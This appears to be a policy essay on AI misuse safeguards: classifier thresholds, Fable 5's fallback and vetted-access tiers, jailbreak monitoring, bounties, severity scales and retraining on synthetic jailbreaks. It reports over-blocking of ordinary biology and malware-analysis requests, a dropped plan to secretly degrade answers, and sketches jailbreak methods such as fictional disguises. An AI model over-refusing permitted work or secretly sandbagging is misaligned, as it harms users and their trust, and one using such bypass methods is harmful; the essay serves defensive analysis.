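
Like Anthropic, Google gets better results from combining a probe with a language model. Its cascade allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google saves money by not running the language model on the most obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when an extreme score is wrong.

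The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone while sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8 per cent to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the cheapest cascade that beats Flash must send it fewer prompts, or mostly short ones. The researchers warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

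The weakest result is for newly disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request. A grader then checked that the rewritten request still got a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of these attacks and Flash missed 20.7 per cent. This was a limited attack, since Gemini had only one try at each request and got no feedback from the probe.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal activity. Google's results suggest the opposite for this kind of attack, although its probe beat Flash on known jailbreaks. The two companies tested different subjects and models, and Google's probe saw only the prompt. An attack that looks harmless in the prompt may become obvious in the activations once the model starts to write an answer, and Anthropic's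 probe could still catch it then. Kramár and colleagues list probes trained on the model's outputs as an important next step.

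## Where the blocking threshold is set and who is exempt

A developer that has built a classifier still has to choose its blocking threshold, which trades missed attacks against false refusals.

Suppose that ten of a million exchanges are harmful. A system that flags 0.05 per cent of exchanges, the rate in Anthropic's trial of its probe-based cascade, blocks 500. At least 490 of those blocks affect legitimate users, so at most one block in 50 is correct. At 0.38 per cent, the rise in refusals that Anthropic measured for its 2025 classifiers, the system blocks 3,800 exchanges. At least 3,790 of those are legitimate, so at most one block in 380 is correct.

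A developer might still prefer the higher rate. Imagine that the two rates are settings of a single classifier, which catches six of the ten harmful exchanges at the first setting and nine at the second. Moving to the second stops three more attacks and blocks 3,297 more legitimate exchanges, or about 1,100 per attack. That is worth doing if a missed attack is worse than 1,100 wrongly blocked requests. More generally, the system should block an exchange when

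$$p\,M>(1-p)\,F,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the exchange is harmful, $M$ is how bad it is to miss a harmful exchange and $F$ is how bad it is to block a legitimate one. If missing a harmful exchange is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the system should block anything with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful. A developer that fears a catastrophe will therefore knowingly block many requests that are almost certainly harmless.

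Those blocks mostly affect people who work near the dangerous subject. If 1 per cent of the million exchanges were about biology and all the mistaken blocks were among them, 490 mistakes would affect about 5 per cent of legitimate biology exchanges, and 3,790 would affect 38 per cent.

### A wider margin for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests a safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

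The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get an answer to a request just over the boundary, while clearly dangerous requests still trigger the classifier. Anthropic said at the end of June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind.

One of these came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to US export controls and a suspension of the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

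This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic intends to block exploit development, according to the list of cybersecurity uses it published after the suspension. The jailbreak therefore went beyond the margin when judged by the type of task, and looks minor only when judged by what it added to other available tools.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity work

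The list has four categories. Anthropic describes them as the intended behaviour of Fable 5's classifiers, which may change.

| Category | What defines it | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Routine for security professionals, but very harmful without permission | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
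| Low-risk dual use | More useful for defence than attack | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, though the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

No blocking threshold can solve the problem of high-risk dual use, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the owner of the target system has agreed, but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either. Anthropic therefore blocks this work by default and exempts people it has vetted.

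The threshold for blocking requests to find software flaws also moves as other models improve, because Anthropic wants to block only what those models can't do. In September 2026, the company began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws, but still redirects requests for penetration testing, exploits and scans of compiled programs for flaws.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says that its new cyber safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives. It also reports a similar reduction in all interventions per session, correct or not, for users of its coding tool Claude Code. Some of the improvement comes from a more accurate classifier and some from the decision to allow searches for software flaws.

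### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system normally passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can also be set to refuse. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked cyber request on a weaker model themselves.

The fallback model needs to be weak in the subject that triggered the block. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 handled every redirected request. With Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 still handles cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 handles biology requests. Opus 5 also has cyber classifiers and passes flagged exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its classifiers check everything it reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a suspicious file could trigger them.

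Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide safety margin easier to justify because it lowers $F$, the loss from a mistaken block. If the weaker model's answer is worth four-fifths as much to the user as Fable's, the user loses only a fifth as much as from an outright refusal. In the example above, the probability at which blocking becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.01 per cent to 0.002 per cent. This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker little useful help, so it needs safety testing too.

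At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent of exchanges in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and each affected session had one flag, a rate of 5 per cent of sessions would equal 0.25 per cent of exchanges. The average is also a poor guide to how often biologists were blocked, since Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

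Benchmarks roughly indicate how much fallback reduces performance on technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9. Anthropic says that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores, although chance could account for some of the five-point gap.

### What users objected to

The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched him to the weaker model. He reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question worked normally soon afterwards. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, from the drug-industry outlet pharmaphorum, reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

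Anthropic drew more anger with a separate plan to secretly degrade Fable's answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and other critics argued that it would undermine benchmarking and public-interest research. Anthropic quickly dropped the secrecy and began sending such requests openly to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

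Hiding the fact that a classifier has fired gives attackers less information to use when changing a prompt. But legitimate users then can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a hidden restriction, so they have no reason to report a mistake. Open fallback gives attackers more feedback, but it also helps users recognise and report false alarms.

Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who thought that concentrating such capabilities would slow scientific progress. It also quoted a more favourable reaction to the release from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who found that Fable 5 outperformed almost every other public model he had used by a considerable margin.

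### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic used to block biology more narrowly. In May 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted the company as aiming to narrowly target "the most pernicious" misuse. By the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because it was more worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability could help gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

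On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), researchers rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

The change mostly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company first said the 85 per cent drop applied to all biology fallbacks, but later described it as applying to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. A virology researcher may have noticed little improvement.

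Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the rate of missed attacks before or after the change, so it doesn't show how much protection the company gave up, if any. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining doesn't have to let more attacks through, because the classifier can learn to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a pathogen.

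Some loss of protection still seems likely, because a system that allows some biology has to make finer distinctions than one that blocks almost all of it, and it can get them wrong. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Research questions are still blocked, which limits this risk because an attacker would have to disguise the work as something closer to a medical or classroom question.

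### How vetted users get fewer restrictions

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already included exemptions for some users in 2025. Anthropic manually vetted each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. It later extended this approach to a whole model, releasing Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that protect important software.

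In October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered reduced safeguards on other Claude models. The new programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting.

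| Access | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Code review, patching, sorting security alerts | No application needed | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | 0 of 50 | 34 |
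| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | No separate tier test | No separate tier test |

Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 per cent of the tasks without any safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats as representing Specialized Access, and 68 per cent under Red Team Access. On these tasks, the classifiers therefore offer essentially no protection against a Red Team user who turns out to be malicious, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

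The blocks under Defense Access are mostly intended, because the benchmark tests offensive operations. They don't measure how often this tier blocks the defensive work it is meant to allow. Anthropic warns that some approved work will still trigger refusals or classifier blocks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show a government-issued photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their security work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. They must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

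Exempt organisations must meet security requirements because an attacker who steals an account could gain its owner's exemption. Anthropic requires organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. It is phasing these keys out, and it can also narrow or withdraw access.

The programme changes only the cyber safeguards. Users with Red Team Access still face the biology classifiers, and Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists. Even at the highest tier, the rules prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Red Team users also face real-time blocks on some especially dangerous actions, such as deploying ransomware.

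Anthropic normally keeps conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse. It says that it does not train on the data and that it logs all human access. The programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. A planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will store the data on the customer's infrastructure and normally leave human review to the customer.

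Until that alternative is ready, some organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme without Anthropic storing their conversations. This seems to be the weakest point in the arrangement, because Anthropic reduces real-time blocking for these customers and also gives up the record that would help it detect misuse later. It therefore relies much more on the initial vetting.

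OpenAI too has restricted its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

### Defenders who are still blocked

Security researchers object that the safeguards hinder the people who repair the damage from attacks. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. The tool refused and directed him to the verification programme. This happened before the release of Fable 5, but the problem partly remains. Anthropic's July list classifies reverse engineering of malware as benign, yet the company warned in October that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by users without an exemption.

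Vetting also excludes some legitimate researchers. Individual bug hunters, however skilled, can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access. Axios points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that these programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

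Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the verification programme to banking's know-your-customer rules, which require a bank to link each account to a real identity. The comparison is useful, but a bank can also watch where the money goes, whereas an AI company that sees a request for an exploit may never learn whether the user had permission to test the target or what happened to the code afterwards.

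Anthropic accepts that defenders need powerful tools. In its October announcement, as reported by NEX Panamá in *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, it argued that the public models need conservative safeguards because the same capabilities help attackers, and that the tiers give defenders a way round those safeguards. In August, it also said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would build Mythos into existing defensive products. This could help people who would never qualify for direct access.

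In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI similarly says it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

Access to the strongest models seems to help defenders a great deal. CNA reports in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, who did not all classify their findings the same way. Anthropic presents this as evidence for expanding the programme, but it also strengthens the critics' case, because it suggests how much defenders may lose if they are refused access.

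## Finding and rating jailbreaks after release

Some attacks will get through wherever a developer sets the blocking threshold, and the developer can only fix the ones it knows about. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company expects to find them by monitoring stored conversations, paying testers, and hiring firms to watch forums and black markets. Governments and independent researchers also report jailbreaks, sometimes without being asked.

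### Monitoring stored conversations

An offline monitor can be slower and more accurate than a real-time classifier, but it can't stop the first answer. Anthropic uses offline monitoring to identify jailbreaks, to estimate how often attacks get past its real-time classifiers, and to measure how often those classifiers block legitimate requests.

Because successful attacks are rare, most of a monitor's flags will probably be false alarms, as they are for real-time classifiers. Reviewers could save time by starting with accounts that have several flags. This would help them find an attacker who returns for weeks, but not one who needs only one answer.

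Anthropic also runs its monitor on the conversations of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of jailbreaks. It can then check how many successful attacks the monitor detects. This test is useful, but it only covers techniques the participants try. They also have little reason to hide from the monitor, since Anthropic pays them for getting past the classifiers.

Monitoring only works on conversations that the developer has kept. If Anthropic learned about a technique six weeks after someone first used it on a Mythos-class model, the earliest conversations would probably be gone, because the 30-day retention period would have passed, unless they had already drawn attention. Anthropic could block the technique from then on, but it might never learn who had used it or what they had obtained. For customers exempt from data retention, Anthropic may have no conversations to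 search.

### Reviewing and suspending accounts

When a monitor flags an account, the developer can investigate and restrict or suspend it. This can interrupt a long project before anyone understands how the jailbreak works. Anthropic also reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on for an exempt organisation if it sees signs of misuse.

A suspended attacker may be able to open another account or use a stolen access key. Suspension can also affect honest researchers, whose test prompts may look like an attacker's. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to penalise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI.

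Anthropic did not publish retention periods or suspension figures when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, so it is hard to judge how much account enforcement contributed to them.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty gives the developer a working technique and evidence of what it can do. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get a fixed set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. They can submit reports at any time. Anthropic uses an internal grading scheme and pays according to how many questions a technique gets the model to answer and how detailed and accurate the answers are.

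The fixed questions let Anthropic compare reports, but they limit what the programme can find. A technique might earn nothing if it works only on other biology questions, or if it gets only one answer, even a very dangerous one. The programme does not cover jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which have a separate reporting channel.

In 2025, the top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak took 50 hours to find. This calculation leaves out time spent on failed attempts. A tester who succeeded in one of every five 50-hour attempts would earn $104 an hour and might be more tempted to sell on the black market. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme would become less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

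### Watching forums and black markets

Anthropic's threat intelligence contractors look for publicly available universal CBRN jailbreaks, black markets that sell jailbreaks, and leaked access keys, especially those belonging to organisations with exemptions. These searches can uncover techniques whose inventors would never join a bounty programme, and can show Anthropic roughly what jailbreaks sell for.

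They will often miss a technique that a small group keeps to itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. The reports suggest demand among dangerous groups but don't establish that Boko Haram has a private universal jailbreak for a well-defended model.

### Reports from governments and outside researchers

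Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's own programmes miss. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, uses inside information about models' safeguards to test them. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by promising designated government partners more early access to some of its future models, which could let them report problems before release.

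Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne where anyone can report a possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. A report depends on someone finding a jailbreak, choosing to disclose it and knowing where to send it. Reports are little help in estimating how many other people have found the same technique and not reported it.

### Why Anthropic thinks this is enough

Anthropic's policy required its ASL-3 protections to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company interpreted this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for an AI model, and its main aim was to change that.

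The case for the safeguards is strongest against someone who relies on publicly available jailbreaks. Anthropic expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It argued that they were hard to discover, that it would notice them quickly, and that it could usually adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

For this estimate to hold, new jailbreaks would have to be rare. If each one stayed usable for five days after it became public, and none overlapped, a new one could appear only once every 25 to 50 days. If detection and repair together took ten days, the interval would have to be 50 to 100 days. Anthropic's estimate therefore depends both on new jailbreaks being rare and on detecting and fixing each one soon after it becomes public.

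Even at that rate, an attacker with a 60-day project would have a working public jailbreak for six to twelve days. Anthropic assumes that attackers need dozens of answers over weeks or months, in which case those days would be of limited use. But the company admits it can't be confident of this assumption. Attackers might get a detailed plan in a few days and then carry it out without the model.

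The company's public demonstration gives some support to its view. Participants who had already answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours of active work to answer the last. At three hours per question, 36 questions would take an attacker 108 hours. That estimate may be too high, because the later questions may have been unusually hard, and an attacker could work on several at once or find a technique that transfers more easily.

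Private jailbreaks are harder to rule out. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one well before all the bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. But if many different techniques work, these people could report ten while the attacker uses an eleventh. Anthropic's argument therefore depends partly on whether retraining against known jailbreaks also blocks unfamiliar ones. Anthropic says it does, but to a lesser degree.

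Bounty hunters can miss jailbreaks that other skilled people find, as happened with the universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade. An attacker could also buy a private jailbreak, but Anthropic considers this unlikely because the seller would have to keep it secret from anyone who might report it.

Anthropic also considered attackers who misuse an exemption, steal the model's weights, or learn what they need through apparently harmless questions. It judged all of these unlikely, because it vets exempt users, protects the weights and trains its classifiers to recognise harmful uses of such questions. It was less confident about attackers who need only a little help or choose a different route to a weapon.

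Anthropic argued that few people would have a reason to look for jailbreaks because the classifiers blocked only a narrow range of uses. That assumption has become weaker since 2025. Fable 5's wider safety margin affects many more legitimate users, and some may look for a way round it, although those with a good fallback model or an exemption have less reason to. Techniques they share could also help attackers.

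Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says that its classifiers and access controls work consistently across these services, but it reports "some technical implementation differences" in monitoring and rapid response. Its internal documentation of how each service meets the ASL-3 requirements is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether every service keeps the same records or receives repairs at the same time. A jailbreak would remain usable for longer on any service that received the repair late.

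Anthropic promised to review its argument at least once a year. It would also watch for changes in the threat, more frequent public jailbreaks, leaked keys and black-market prices above its bounties. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would have to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The warning signs are sensible, but Anthropic may not be able to see most of them. If no universal jailbreaks appear on forums, that could mean that none exist or that the people who have them are keeping them private.

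### How serious is a jailbreak?

Developers also need to decide which reports to deal with first. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale has five levels:

- CJS-0, informational
- CJS-1, low
- CJS-2, medium
- CJS-3, high
- CJS-4, critical

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional severity level. Capability gain measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, and breadth measures how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Anthropic intends each severity level to be several times more serious than the one below.

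A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further steps. Otherwise, the formula's provisional level is a minimum, and reviewers can raise it if it seems to understate the danger, for example because there is no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

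In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the framework is meant to give developers a common way to judge attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

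The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Cyberattack abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
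| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. This limit is important because simply adding the scores would give a public technique with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 the same total as a much more powerful but obscure one with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1.

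Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, shows how both scales work. Anthropic imagines one jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and another that does so today, when every scanner can.

To compare the scales, suppose that someone has posted the jailbreak online, and that it works only on this flaw, gives expert-level results and is easy for a novice to use. The scores below are illustrative.

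| Component | Anthropic, December 2021 | Anthropic, 2026 | Forum, December 2021 | Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | High | Not needed | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Full score | Not needed | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Serious, and reviewers can raise it further | CJS-0 | 9 of 12 points | 6 of 12 points, but no capability gain |

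In 2021, Anthropic's reviewers would have had good reason to raise the rating, because even a narrow jailbreak would have revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. By 2026, the same answer gives an attacker no new information. On the Forum's scale, the jailbreak keeps its six points for ease of deployment and discovery, but these can't make up for the lack of capability gain. The Forum says a zero means that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

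This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But the rating in the Log4Shell example covers only one answer, and the same jailbreak may produce others. A jailbreak that gets a model to find an old flaw in a demonstration might later get it to find an unknown one. Reviewers therefore need to test what else the jailbreak can do before they rate it zero.

The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a rival model is just as capable and easier to jailbreak, a jailbreak of the better-defended model may give attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Several developers could then each rate their own jailbreaks as minor because the others' models were also vulnerable. Anthropic avoided this problem in its ASL-3 argument by measuring harm against the tools that attackers would have had in 2023. A fixed baseline like this is better for judging how much risk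 the industry has added, though a moving one better reflects how much fixing a particular jailbreak would help.

Anthropic gives a jailbreak a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so a researcher who reports it privately can lower its rating. The lower rating may be a fair estimate of the immediate danger, but someone else could find the same technique later, and reviewers would then have to score it again.

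Both scales cover only cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, which helps explain the interest in a common scale. A scale for biology would need to score breadth and ease of use differently, because an attacker may still need weeks of laboratory work after getting a good answer.

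### The dispute over disclosure

A severity scale is of little use if researchers can't report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that there is often no safe way to do so. According to them, in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For CBRN jailbreaks, a researcher had to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

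Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, which let users mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Neither tool let them explain a technique or find out whether anyone had acted on their report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

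Google says that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a separate classifier is quicker to repair than the model. Even a slow repair can't start until someone knows about the problem, so Google's argument seems a weak reason not to accept reports.

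Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, because a record that they knew about a risk could help someone prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but they don't show that it caused any developer to ignore a report.

Their objection to the NDAs is stronger. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on another company's model may therefore be unable to warn that company. But in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws in its systems, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every AI company affected.

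Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there are good reasons to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, and that the answers it produces may stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the vulnerability. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. This seems a better compromise than an indefinite ban on disclosure, which also prevents the public from learning how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

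Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules that researchers can't see. They have a reason to grade strictly, because acknowledging a universal jailbreak can damage their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public grading rules and appeals to an independent expert. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has an interest in how outside testing works, but he has also seen developers dispute the severity of its findings.

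Anthropic has already met several of these demands for cybersecurity. Its Fable 5 channel requires no NDA, lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing, and allows them to warn other developers. But it pays nothing and covers only one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The greater danger of publishing biological details may also be a reason, but it doesn't explain why researchers can't say that a jailbreak existed once it has been fixed.

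Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they share. For the longer term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on repairs. Their model is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to take part.

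## Retraining on synthetic jailbreaks

A jailbreak report may contain only one working prompt. If the developer blocks that exact wording, an attacker can get around the block by changing a few words. Training a classifier on the single prompt is not much better, because one example doesn't show which parts of the prompt matter. If the attacker happened to mention a chemistry teacher, the classifier might learn to block any prompt that mentions one.

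Rapid response means retraining a defence soon after someone discovers a new jailbreak. One method is jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of an observed jailbreak as training data. Anthropic instead trained its original classifiers on conversations based on a written constitution.

### From one attack to a new classifier

Suppose a developer's monitor finds that someone obtained instructions for a banned chemical by presenting the request as part of a stage play. The developer repeats the attack to confirm that it works, then gives it to a language model along with a list of other harmful requests. The model writes a new prompt for each request, using the same disguise. Because the plots, characters and substances differ, a classifier trained on these prompts is more likely to learn what the attacks have in common.

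The developer then labels the new prompts. Labelling them all as harmful would introduce errors, because the generator makes mistakes even when told to write harmful prompts. A variant may leave out the harmful request and contain only a harmless scene about a pharmacist. To catch these failures, the developer can send each variant to a model without safeguards and keep only those that get a harmful answer.

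As with the original classifiers, the developer also adds harmless conversations to the training data, including some that use the same disguise as the attack, such as a play about a baker. The developer keeps older attacks in the data too, because a classifier trained only on the latest one may get worse at detecting the others.

After retraining the classifier, the developer sets its threshold and tests it on attacks left out of the training data. These attacks should at least use requests that aren't in the training data, and ideally come from different people or a different generator. The developer also runs the classifier on ordinary traffic to see how many more legitimate requests it would block than the old one. If both results are acceptable, the developer replaces the old classifier and watches for new jailbreaks.

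### The experiment behind rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retraining on synthetic jailbreaks could work from only a few examples. The models it used are now long out of date, but the study still matters because Anthropic cited it in 2025 as an important reason it believed it could repair jailbreaks quickly.

The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six existing attack strategies: rewriting a prompt automatically until it works, hiding the request inside a different task, telling the model to follow new rules, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, escalating over several turns, and encoding the request. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each model, Llama Guard 2 checked the prompts but not the replies.

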